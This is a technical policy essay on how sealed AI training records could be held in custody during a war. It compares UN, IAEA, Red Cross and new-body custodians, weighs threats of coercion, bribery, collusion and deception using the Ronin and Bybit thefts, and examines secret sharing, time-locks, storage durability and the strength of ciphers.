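| UN Secretariat | The sealed UNMOVIC archive | Permanent members of the Security Council | Its headquarters are in a likely belligerent |
| IAEA | Decades of handling states' nuclear secrets | Governments on its board and those that fund it | A quarrel over AI could harm its nuclear inspections |
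| Red Cross | Working between enemies in wartime | Any belligerent that controls access to prisoners | The role could cost it access to victims |
| New AI body | None | Depends on its founding treaty | The United States and China have not backed it |

The Security Council would be a poor choice to decide whether to open the records. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so in a war between them the guilty side could keep its own records closed. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on enforcement measures, and members have rarely applied the rule.

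The Council could get round the veto by having the records open on a fixed date unless it voted for a delay. It set a similar rule for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, no resolution passed to stop them, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions. But if the date for opening the AI records fell during the war, B could veto a delay and force A's records open, which is the outcome A would fear most.

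The parties would do better to leave the Council out and sign a custody agreement with the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. This would reduce the permanent members' influence but not remove it, because they can veto the appointment of a secretary-general. In 1996 the United States alone blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The agreement could give the key share to a named archivist with a fixed term, and bar the secretary-general from instructing the archivist about the share or dismissing them over it.

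No single government has a veto on the IAEA's board, and the agency has more experience than any other candidate at keeping secrets for governments that distrust each other. Its inspectors need access to nuclear sites in many countries, and a state that blamed the agency for the opening of sealed records could retaliate by restricting that access. Its statute concerns atomic energy, so its members would have to approve holding AI records. The agency's dispute with Iran would make it a poor custodian for Iran's records, but would not disqualify it in a war between other countries.

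The Red Cross would probably refuse to hold the records or a share of the key, even though enemies already trust it to visit prisoners and carry messages between the two sides. It would have good reason to refuse. Its delegates can visit a prison only while the government running it allows them to, and they keep that access by staying out of political controversies and keeping what they see confidential. The rules of the International Criminal Court exempt Red Cross staff from testifying about their work. If the Red Cross's key share helped to show that a government had broken an AI treaty, that government could shut the delegates out, and prisoners would suffer. Withholding the share would anger the other side.

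The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, and only Swiss citizens sit on its governing assembly. Negotiators who gave one key share to Switzerland and another to the Committee would therefore be relying on Switzerland for both.

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission said on 22 September 2026 that they want UN members to consider a new AI body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The body would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

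A body founded for this purpose would have no older mission to protect, and its treaty could set custody rules and exclude vetoes. It could hire people who understand training records and keep them separate from the staff who verify compliance, so that staff who suspected a state of violations could not open its files. Governments would first have to create the body, and if neither the United States nor China joined, it could not require either to deposit records. It might still hold a key share for them if both agreed, as might any other outsider.

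Until such a body exists, the UN Secretariat and the IAEA are the more practical choices. Each should hold one share and no decryption key for any ciphertext it stores. The two shares should be in different countries, so one should be moved if both would otherwise be in Vienna. The two organisations could fill two of the six neutral seats but should not fill four, because the same large governments fund both and could pressure them together.

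## How might custodians be coerced, deceived or drawn into collusion?

An attacker who wants the records opened early, or kept closed, has to get enough custodians to break their promise. It can force them, bribe them, conspire with them or trick them. A higher threshold gives some protection against force, bribery and conspiracy, but almost none against trickery.

### Four routes to the same result

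Coercion includes invasion, threats against officials, and legal orders from a government with power over the custodian. It can happen without visible violence, as when two bank officers signed formally correct orders giving up Czechoslovakia's gold in 1939, or when American sanctions cut off court officials' bank cards in 2025. The enemy benefits from forcing the records open, while a guilty depositor benefits from forcing custodians to keep them closed. If the number of custodians needed to open the records rises from four of seven to five, the enemy must coerce one more custodian, but the depositor can block the opening by coercing three rather than four.

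A briber must also reach enough custodians to meet the threshold, but bribery costs less because the buyer may need only one clerk at each who can open the safe. In an example from *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, Trudy advertises $100 for each share of Alice's secret. Bob, who holds one share, reasons that if nobody else sells, his share alone reveals nothing, and if many others sell, the secret is lost anyway and he has missed out on $100. A higher threshold raises the total Trudy must pay, but it also makes it easier for each seller to believe that his own share does no harm.

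A guilty depositor can pay custodians to lose their shares, which is relatively safe for everyone involved. A custodian could burn the card holding the share and report an accident. That would be hard to disprove because honest experts also lose keys, as happened in the cryptographers' failed election.

Custodians may collude without an outsider paying them. If four shares are enough to recover the key, four custodian governments that are curious about a rival's models, or that have a common ally who is, can secretly combine theirs. Raising the threshold to five helps only if the fifth custodian is outside the group. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that the person who shared the secret normally cannot detect such collusion, let alone prove it.

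Honest custodians can still be deceived. They might act on a forged joint request, or use software that displays one record and decrypts another. They could also be tricked into rejecting a genuine request, so either belligerent could benefit from deceiving them. Requiring seven custodians instead of four doesn't help if they all rely on the same false display.

Nobody has attacked an escrow of AI records, but thieves have defeated the threshold schemes that guard cryptocurrency. In the two cases below, American investigators concluded that the thieves worked for North Korea, so the attacks also show what a state can do.

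### Five signatures through one company

Ronin is a payment network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 it had nine validators (computers with signing keys), and five of them had to approve any withdrawal. On 23 March thieves used two transactions to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's post-mortem, the attackers deceived one employee with a phishing message and worked their way from his account to all four. The fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers used it to get the fifth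 signature, so they had to compromise only one organisation, although the signing rule appeared to require at least two.

During the pandemic, IANA's officers lent their credentials to staff. Wartime custodians would be under pressure to make similar loans. A custodian whose capital is under bombardment might ask a neighbour to look after its share for a month. The treaty could require the custodians to renew all the shares when such a loan ends, so that any copy the neighbour still held would not work with the new ones.

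Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft after six days, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. If a spy copied key shares, the originals would still be in their safes and nothing would be missing, so custodians might never get a similar warning.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine validators, according to Fortune (2022). This made theft harder, but any two validators could then block a withdrawal, and Sky Mavis's four could do so alone. The same change would be dangerous for an archive. If each of nine custodians has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its share, raising the threshold from five to eight increases the risk of permanent loss from 0.09 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The company also added validators, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100.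 This remedy suits custody better, though extra validators add security only if different organisations run them.

### Honest signers and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, at the time the largest theft of its kind. At least three authorised people approved the transfer, as the wallet's rules required. Bybit (2025) reported that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The company had an obvious interest in publicising that finding, but independent analysts also placed the weak point at a supplier.

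The signers used a web application made by another company, Safe. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the attackers tricked one of Safe's developers, took over his computer and stole the temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. They worked during his usual hours to avoid notice, then altered the application.

According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the altered code behaved normally for every customer except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code saved a copy, replaced the transfer with another instruction, obtained the signature, and put the original back. The substituted instruction gave the attackers control of the wallet.

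Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. Rivas and his co-authors agree, but add that the data was not human-readable and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking instruction in January. Bybit also had an automated system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but a withdrawal approved by the right people may look normal. The FBI blamed North Korea within days, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

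Custodians using threshold decryption would face the same problem. To open snapshot 57, each custodian enters a long number from the stored file and applies its share of the decryption key. If a shared program displayed "snapshot 57" but supplied the number for snapshot 200, they would all help open the wrong record. The program could also send the resulting key to the wrong recipient.

Rivas and his colleagues recommend simpler software, devices that show the signer what is being approved, and a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. The Wilson Center also recommends delays for large transfers. Custodians could easily adopt all of these measures because they would rarely open records. Each custodian should have an offline device, from a different supplier, that performs only this calculation. Before using its key share, the custodian would check the number and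 the recipient against a list published when the records were deposited, then read the result to the other custodians over the telephone.

Custodians have to test their key shares every few years, and an attacker could disguise a real opening of the records as a test, just as Bybit's attackers disguised their theft as a routine transfer. Each test should therefore use a dummy record that every custodian can recognise.

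### Hiding the custodians

An attacker can't threaten or bribe a custodian it can't identify. In *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, Blaze (1996) proposed a scheme based on this idea. A key's owner would split it into 5,000 shares, any 500 of which could rebuild it, and send them to randomly chosen computers across the internet. Each share would carry a label, a digital signature and instructions about when to release it. The owner would then destroy the list of recipients.

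Since nobody would know who held the shares, anyone who wanted the key would have to broadcast a public request. Holders might have instructions to wait a week before answering, which would give the owner time to denounce a false request with a signed message. The key could still be recovered after the loss of 4,500 shares, and it would stay secret even if a spy stole 499. Blaze soon renamed the paper *Oblivious key escrow* and added a technique called oblivious multicast as a possible basis for such a system.

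Blaze left the holders free to ignore their instructions. In an emergency, the police could explain their case on television and ask the public for shares. Blaze called the risk that this would persuade enough holders "angry mob cryptanalysis". The risk would be severe in a war, because a belligerent could broadcast that opening its enemy's records would save lives, and it would have to convince only one holder in ten. Its own citizens might make up more than a tenth of the holders. Blaze wrote that he was not completely serious in proposing the scheme as a general solution.

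A hidden group is safer if its members change before an attacker can find them. *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, by Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, describes such a system for a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A verifiable lottery selects a nominating committee, and each nominator secretly chooses one member of the next committee to hold the secret. The nominator publishes a new temporary public key and encrypts the matching private key so that only the chosen person can read it.

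The current holders then divide their shares among the temporary keys without knowing who controls those keys. Publishing anything reveals who the holders are, so they erase their old secrets first, and by the time an attacker identifies a holder, that person no longer has a share.

The design fails if an attacker controls too many of the participants. Suppose it controls a fraction f of them. About that fraction of the nominators will be corrupt and will nominate other corrupt members. Honest nominators choose at random, so a fraction f of their choices will be corrupt as well. The corrupt fraction of the holding committee is therefore about

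$$f + (1-f)f = 1-(1-f)^2.$$

The attacker's share of the holders reaches one half when f is 1 − √0.5, or about 29 per cent. An attacker with 25 per cent of the participants gets about 44 per cent of the holders, and one with 30 per cent gets 51 per cent.

The 29 per cent figure may not be much of an obstacle to a state. On many blockchains, participants have influence in proportion to the currency they own, so a government could buy influence. A treaty could instead use a closed list of officials. Suppose it lists 200 people from many countries, a secret lottery gives seven of them one share each, and four shares are needed to rebuild the key. An enemy that could not tell who held the shares would have to corrupt 100 of the 200 people to have an even chance of getting four shares.

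But secrecy would also hide failures from the parties. They could not inspect a holder's safe, replace someone who had died, or hold a government responsible for a share it denied having. A depositor would have to trust people it could not identify to keep its most valuable military software secret. If too few shares turned up after the war, nobody would know who was to blame.

### Identifying a custodian who sells

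Another defence doesn't hide who the custodians are, but tries to make betrayal provable. With ordinary secret sharing, if a custodian's share turns up for sale, the depositor can't prove who leaked it, because the depositor created the share and could have leaked it to frame the custodian.

Goyal and his co-authors solve this by making each share from two parts. Only the custodian knows the first part, so the depositor cannot forge evidence against the custodian. The second part is a share of a secret that only the depositor knows, which lets the depositor trace a leak. If the depositor obtains the buyer's software and the material the sellers submitted, a tracing procedure can identify at least one seller and produce evidence that a judge can check.

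The depositor could obtain the material a custodian submits if Trudy, the buyer, was secretly working for it or if the police caught her. A custodian that answers an advertisement would therefore risk being traced. But an enemy intelligence service would keep what it bought, leaving the depositor with nothing to trace. Goyal and his colleagues describe tracing as a deterrent rather than foolproof security. They also note that it becomes meaningless once enough custodians pool their shares to reach the threshold, because they can then rebuild the secret without a buyer.

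Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, made tracing more efficient. They consider a group whose members hold too few shares to recover the secret, so they build their shares into a program and sell it. A buyer who adds enough more shares gets the secret. Investigators who seize the program can feed it dummy shares and work out from its outputs whose shares it contains.

Research on traceable secret sharing is still unsettled. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that sellers could easily build programs that defeat the tracing in all the earlier schemes. The paper's replacement schemes also work with more complicated release rules, which would include requiring one belligerent and four of six neutrals. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) then proved an impossibility result for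 programs that store information from earlier tests.

Tracing can also conflict with the checks that protect custodians from a dishonest depositor. If anyone can verify that a share is genuine, the seller's program can too, and can then refuse to respond to an investigator's dummy shares. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TSS-PV*, call this the "Provenance Paradox" and propose a scheme meant to allow both tracing and verification. Custodians of AI records would need both, since neither they nor the depositor can assume the other is honest.

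### Paying custodians to betray each other

Dziembowski and his colleagues try to deter collusion by a group large enough to open the secret. A careful group could use multiparty computation rather than simply exchange shares. This technique lets several computers calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The group's members would learn the secret without obtaining evidence against one another.

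One scheme requires an enormous number of hash calculations to rebuild the secret illegally. A single machine can do them quickly, but machines that work together while hiding their inputs from each other are too slow. At least one conspirator must therefore do the calculations directly, which gives it a record it can use as proof against another conspirator. Honest custodians avoid most of this work when they open the secret at the agreed time.

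Before receiving their shares, the custodians pay deposits into an automated contract. If a member of the group submits valid proof against a custodian before the agreed opening date, the contract confiscates that custodian's deposit and could give part of it to the informer. Even a depositor working with all the other custodians cannot frame an honest one. But if a single party controls enough custodians to reach the threshold, as when four allied governments take orders from one capital, nobody will inform on it.

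The size of the deposit is another problem. If an enemy's models are worth $10 billion to a custodian state and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will report the betrayal, the deposit must exceed $20 billion to make betrayal unprofitable. Few neutral states would tie up that much money for the length of a war, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would forfeit the deposit anyway. Losing its seat or facing trade penalties might worry it more, but other governments would have to impose them.

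The proof might be more useful to a whistleblower. An official who copied the record of the calculations could show publicly that her government had opened the archive, which the depositor could not otherwise establish. She would need to do so before the records were opened legally, because the proof would be worthless after that.

A guilty depositor could pay a custodian to destroy its share, and none of these schemes would catch it. They rely on evidence that someone used a share, and burning the card that holds it leaves no such evidence.

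### Making the key slow to recover

The defences described so far try to stop an attacker from collecting enough shares. Delay is meant to limit the damage if the attacker succeeds. Adi Shamir suggested leaving some bits of a key out of escrow, so that even someone with all the shares would have to search for the rest. He wanted to prevent mass surveillance, because a government could run the search for a few suspects but not for everyone.

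If the depositor withheld 60 bits of each of the 356 file keys in the earlier example, a machine trying a trillion keys a second would need up to 13 days for one file and 13 years for all of them. A belligerent with a thousand such machines would need up to 19 minutes for one file and five days for the whole archive. This defence is therefore poorly suited to states that might fight over AI, because they have more computing power than almost anyone else.

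Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, found a further weakness in some versions, which they call early recovery. An attacker who can search for the missing bits before getting any shares can read the records as soon as the shares arrive. In their own scheme, the depositor puts the key inside a "time capsule", an encrypted package that takes a set amount of computing to open, and splits the capsule among the custodians. Nobody can start that computation until enough custodians combine their shares.

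When the custodians receive their shares, they can check that the capsule contains the right key and that opening it will take no more work than promised. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) presents the scheme as a cushion against a total breakdown of trust, such as a new government deciding to ignore the rules. An offensive that overran several custodian states in a month would be a similar emergency.

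Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a way to make extra machines less useful. In their best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand machines are no faster than one. If the solver starts from 2 and divides by 253, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The depositor uses the last number to hide the key.

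The depositor can skip most of the work because it knows that 253 is 11 × 23, and can therefore work out that the remainders of powers of 2, when divided by 253, repeat every 110 steps. Ten squarings produce 2^1024. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 34 when divided by 110, 2^1024 leaves the same remainder as 2^34, which is 71. With a hundred trillion squarings and a number too large to factor, this shortcut saves the depositor years of computing.

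A faster machine still shortens the wait, and nobody can predict how fast machines will become. Dziembowski and his colleagues warn that an adversary with better hardware or algorithms may finish much sooner than an honest user. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

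A network of computers can control the date more precisely. *vetKeys* (Cerulli, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes a blockchain whose computers jointly produce decryption keys on request. A depositor could encrypt a record to a label such as "1 January 2032", and the network would produce the matching key on that day. No solver has to run a machine for years, and extra computing power does not bring the date forward. But if enough of the network's operators colluded, they could secretly produce the key early. The depositor would again rely on a threshold of custodians, and these might be private companies that never signed the treaty.

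Delay also holds up the people entitled to the records, because inspectors would have to do the same computing as a thief, perhaps on slower machines. Delay is most useful for model weights, since a stolen snapshot may be worth much less after a year. Compute logs could be kept without a delay, so that inspectors would have some evidence during the peace talks.

### Custodians with their hands tied

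Supporters of public custodians can argue that Blaze's approach leaves a secret holder isolated if an intelligence service finds her. She cannot ask a court, a newspaper or her own government for help without revealing that she holds a share. A national archive publicly known to be a custodian can refuse openly, and a threat against it quickly becomes a diplomatic incident.

Domestic law could strengthen that refusal, a protection that Clipper's escrow agents lacked. A custodian state could make it a crime for anyone, including ministers, to use or hand over the share without an order that an independent court had published at least 30 days earlier. If a belligerent then threatened the government, ministers could truthfully reply that they had no power to comply. They would have to persuade parliament to change the law, and the debate would warn the other custodians in time to issue new shares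 and erase their old ones.

This seems more promising than hiding the custodians, but the argument rests on how institutions usually behave, and nobody has tested it with a key share in wartime. The law would not stop an invading army. The Crypto AG affair suggests it might not stop the country's own intelligence service either, so the statute would have to cover that service by name. A ban on release would also not prevent the archive from blocking a legitimate opening by withholding its share. The same law should require the archive to use its share once the conditions for opening are met, and let either belligerent or any other party to the treaty ask the court to enforce that duty.

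Some secrecy would still help. A state could announce which institution is responsible for its share while hiding the location of the safe and the names of the officers who can open it. An attacker could still threaten the government but would not know which officials to bribe, and the other parties would know whom to hold responsible if the share disappeared.

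## Would the sealed copies and their encryption survive a long war?

A custodian can resist every threat and bribe and still lose the records to a missile or a worn-out drive. More copies of the ciphertext would make that less likely, but would also give spies more to steal. Nobody can take back a stolen copy, so the thief can read it if someone breaks the cipher ten years later.

### Full copies or fragments

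Suppose each storage site has a 10 per cent chance of losing its data during the war, and a separate 10 per cent chance that a spy copies it. With three full copies of a 400 TB archive, the chance of losing them all is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. But the chance that a spy copies at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

Erasure coding is another way to survive the loss of a site. It uses the same kind of curve as Shamir's secret sharing, but uses data where Shamir's scheme uses random numbers. To protect the numbers 42 and 7, for example, an engineer draws the line 42 + 7x and stores its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 49, 56 and 63. Any two of these fragments are enough to recover both numbers. From the last two, 63 − 56 = 7 and 56 − 2·7 = 42. The three fragments take 1.5 times as much space as the original data, compared with twice as much for two full copies.

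Engineers could split the archive's ciphertext into four 100 TB pieces and calculate seven fragments of the same size from them. Any four fragments would restore the full ciphertext.

| Arrangement | Total storage | Chance of losing the archive | Chance a spy gets all the ciphertext | Chance a spy gets any of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 400 TB | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three full copies | 1,200 TB | 0.1% | 27% | 27% |
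| Seven full copies | 2,800 TB | 0.00001% | 52% | 52% |
| Seven fragments, any four enough | 700 TB | 0.3% | 0.3% | 52% |

The main reason to use fragments is that a spy would have to steal from four sites to get the whole archive. Fragments also save money, but not enough to matter. At $90 for a 2 TB drive, they would cost about $31,500, compared with $54,000 for three full copies. The fragmented archive is slightly easier to destroy than three full copies, and the difference grows in a worse war. If each site had a 30 per cent chance of losing its data, the chance of losing all three full copies would be 2.7 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for losing the fragmented archive.

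A fragment still reveals more than a share of a secret does. In Shamir's scheme the 7 would be random, so the 49 would reveal nothing about the 42, but here it reveals that the two stored numbers add up to 49. Many erasure codes keep the original pieces as the first few fragments, so one stolen fragment could contain 50 complete encrypted snapshots. Engineers can avoid this by coding each snapshot separately. A thief who robbed one site and later broke the cipher would then have at most a quarter of each model.

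### What recent wars did to stored data

Ukraine got much of its data out in time. Its law had required the government to keep certain data on servers inside the country, but parliament relaxed the rule about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. In June 2022, Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre, and that the government kept working because it had quickly moved its systems to cloud data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices for officials to fill, and later said it had helped move more than 10,000 TB of data. That is 25 times the size of the hypothetical archive.

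Before a crisis, a state that deposits AI records would also need to change any law against sending them abroad. Ukraine wanted to save its data, but a government that had broken an AI agreement might let the last week of peace pass without sending anything, so the parties would need to make the deposits earlier.

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Neither country had started the war, so a data centre may be in danger even outside the warring countries.

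Cloud customers often rely on "availability zones", separate data centres in the same region that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attacks defeated the usual recovery plans by knocking out two of the UAE's three zones at once and impairing one in Bahrain. If custodians had kept a full copy in each UAE zone, one would probably have survived. A four-of-seven code needs any four of its seven fragments to recover the record. If custodians had split the fragments three, two and two across the same zones, the loss of any two zones would have left at most three. The code therefore needs seven sites that one attack cannot reach together.

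The reports describe long outages more clearly than lost data. On 30 April Amazon still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) repeats an earlier internal account that one site had lost 14 racks of servers and that fire suppression had caused flooding. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that used the damaged region, moved to another region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. This is evidence that one customer needed its own backup, but it doesn't show that the drones destroyed anyone's last copy.

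A cyberattack can reach a backup too. On 17 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, attackers wiped data at two large Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad. Hamidreza Amouzegar, a manager at the company that supplied banking software, wrote that his colleagues tried the backup site and found the "same story there", according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). This is one engineer's account, but the weakness he describes is common, because a bank's backup has to be ready to take over at any moment and so stays connected. Custodians of AI records can instead keep their drives unplugged and locked away.

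Nine months later a missile hit a Bank Sepah building in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre, but an Iranian military spokesman called it a branch, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the attackers were aiming at the data.

The law of war gives an archive some protection. An attacker may strike a data centre that serves both civilians and an army only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, which can include the loss of their data. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that large cloud companies do not disclose who their customers are or where they keep each customer's data. A custodian that rented space from one of them might unknowingly share a building with a belligerent's army, so a separate building would be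 safer. The parties could announce the location of one vault to prevent an accidental strike, and keep the other locations secret in case someone attacked the announced vault deliberately.

### Checking that a custodian still has the file

A custodian may not notice that its drives have failed, or may not admit it. The other parties could check by asking it to send them the whole archive, but sending 400 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take 37 days.

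Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski proposed a quicker check in 2007, called a proof of retrievability. Before handing over an encrypted file, its owner adds spare data that can repair small gaps and hides random blocks, called sentinels, at secret positions. The custodian cannot tell the sentinels from the rest of the ciphertext. From time to time, the owner asks for the blocks at a few of those positions. A custodian that has lost a large part of the file has probably lost some sentinels too, and will give wrong answers. If it has lost only a little, it may pass, but the spare data can repair the damage.

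Each question reveals where some of the sentinels are, so the owner can't use them again. The owner also has to keep the positions secret, which is a problem when the owner is a belligerent and its enemy wants to check as well. For wartime custody, a hash tree over the ciphertext would probably work better, because anyone who knows the published root can check a block against it.

Suppose the custodian divides the 400 TB into 100 billion blocks of 4,000 bytes. The belligerents each supply a random number, and together the two numbers select 460 blocks. The custodian sends those blocks with the 37 neighbouring hashes that link each one to the root, about 2.4 megabytes in all. If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, the chance that at least one of them is among the 460 is

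$$1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99.$$

The spare data would need to be enough to repair losses of up to about 1 per cent, because a custodian that has lost less than that has a fair chance of passing a check.

Three custodians could cheat by keeping one copy between them and answering every question from it. The depositor can prevent this by encrypting each site's copy under a different key, so that no two copies contain the same blocks. None of these checks can detect a custodian that has kept its copy safely and sold a duplicate.

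### Drives that wear out

The cost estimates assume solid-state drives, which suit a running data centre better than long storage without power. They store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to hold its data for only one year without power. Manufacturers say magnetic tape can last about 30 years in storage, but new tape drives can read tapes from at most the previous two generations, so custodians would also have to keep old drives working.

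The equipment needed to read a sealed copy can become scarce, as happened with the BBC's Domesday Project, a survey of British life published on special laser discs in 1986. By about 2002 so few working players remained that specialists had to rescue the contents.

Custodians could avoid this by moving the archive to new media every five years. They could copy the ciphertext without the key, and observers could check the new copy against the published hash. But the old drives would still contain the archive. Over 30 years, three sites would retire 18 complete sets, and a spy could get the ciphertext from any set that custodians failed to destroy.

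### How long the cipher has to last

A thief who has two shares of a 3-of-5 key learns nothing about the key, however powerful his computers are. The cipher that protects the records, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has no such guarantee, because nobody has proved that it is hard to break. Experts trust AES because cryptographers have publicly tried to break it since the 1990s without finding a practical attack.

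Spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until they can read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing this (quoted in Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he would not mind if somebody read his Amazon purchases by then.

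AI records fall between these extremes. A model's weights may be worth little to an enemy after ten years, but training data that includes medical files or intelligence reports could remain sensitive for a lifetime.

An archive's size offers little protection against theft. A spy may want only the finished model, and could copy a 2 TB snapshot of it in under four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying the whole archive would take 37 days, and somebody might notice.

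### Quantum computers and the lock on each file key

A large quantum computer would threaten some kinds of encryption much more than others. Public-key methods such as RSA and ElGamal rely on the difficulty of problems such as factoring a large number or finding a discrete logarithm. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly by exploiting a hidden mathematical pattern in them.

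AES has no known pattern of that sort. The best general quantum attack, which Lov Grover published in 1996, searches through N keys in roughly √N steps. For a 256-bit key, that means about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. A machine performing a trillion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years. Using a million machines would speed up the search only about a thousandfold, because the gain from Grover's method grows with the square root of the number of machines.

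The records would still be vulnerable if the depositor encrypted each file key with ElGamal and stored it beside the record, as in threshold decryption, because a thief would attack ElGamal instead of AES. Splitting every file key with Shamir's scheme avoids this if couriers carry the shares. If the depositor sent the shares over the internet under ordinary public-key encryption, a spy could record the messages and decrypt them later.

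The other option is a post-quantum method, which uses public keys but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, protects key exchange. Custodians would need a threshold version of it.

### What AI systems found in 2026

Until 2026, the main danger to well-chosen public-key methods was a quantum computer that nobody had built. On 2 December that year, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, but judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

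Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The faults are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They also moved up their plans to replace their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

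Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to infer which methods had failed from the list of what the NSA told its users to look for. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves had probably failed. These curves protect much of the web and rely on the discrete logarithm problem for points on a curve. The NSA still accepted larger curves and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

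*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one common 256-bit curve was broken. Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The evidence seems stronger for elliptic curves than for RSA, but neither the government nor the companies had confirmed that either was affected.

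AES has held up well. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the full 128-bit version and fourteen in the 256-bit version. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that one of the company's models found a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher. The attack worked on seven rounds of the 128-bit version, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

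In November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM. Bellovin thinks it may show that the structured lattices in some post-quantum methods are weaker than unstructured ones. But he says using the result would require a quantum computer larger than the universe.

These discoveries matter more for AI records than for most secrets, because the states that deposit the records would also have the best codebreaking models. A belligerent could find a weakness and tell nobody. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the faults the companies reported, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. Custodians would know even less about what each side could read.

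The checks on key shares could fail too. Pedersen's scheme assumes that the depositor cannot solve the discrete logarithm problem by the day of the deposit. That assumption looked safe when the only known danger was a future quantum computer. It is less safe if the depositor's own AI might find a shortcut. Custodians should at least avoid 256-bit elliptic curves.

### Two ciphers, or none

The depositor can guard against one cipher failing by using two. A stream cipher turns a key into a long string of random-looking bits and combines them with the data by exclusive-or, the same operation used to split Clipper's keys. If the depositor applies two different ciphers with unrelated keys, a thief who breaks one must still break the other. Each belligerent could nominate a cipher that it trusts. With two keys for each of the 356 files in the earlier example, each custodian's shares would grow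 from 11 to about 23 kilobytes. The second cipher would not help if the depositor delivered both keys by the same insecure route.

If a cipher begins to look weak during the war, custodians can wrap their copies in a new layer of encryption without opening the old one. This protects the copies still in their vaults, but not any that a spy has already stolen. AI companies could replace the encryption on their own systems in 2027, but a depositor could not strengthen the encryption on a stolen archive from 2025.

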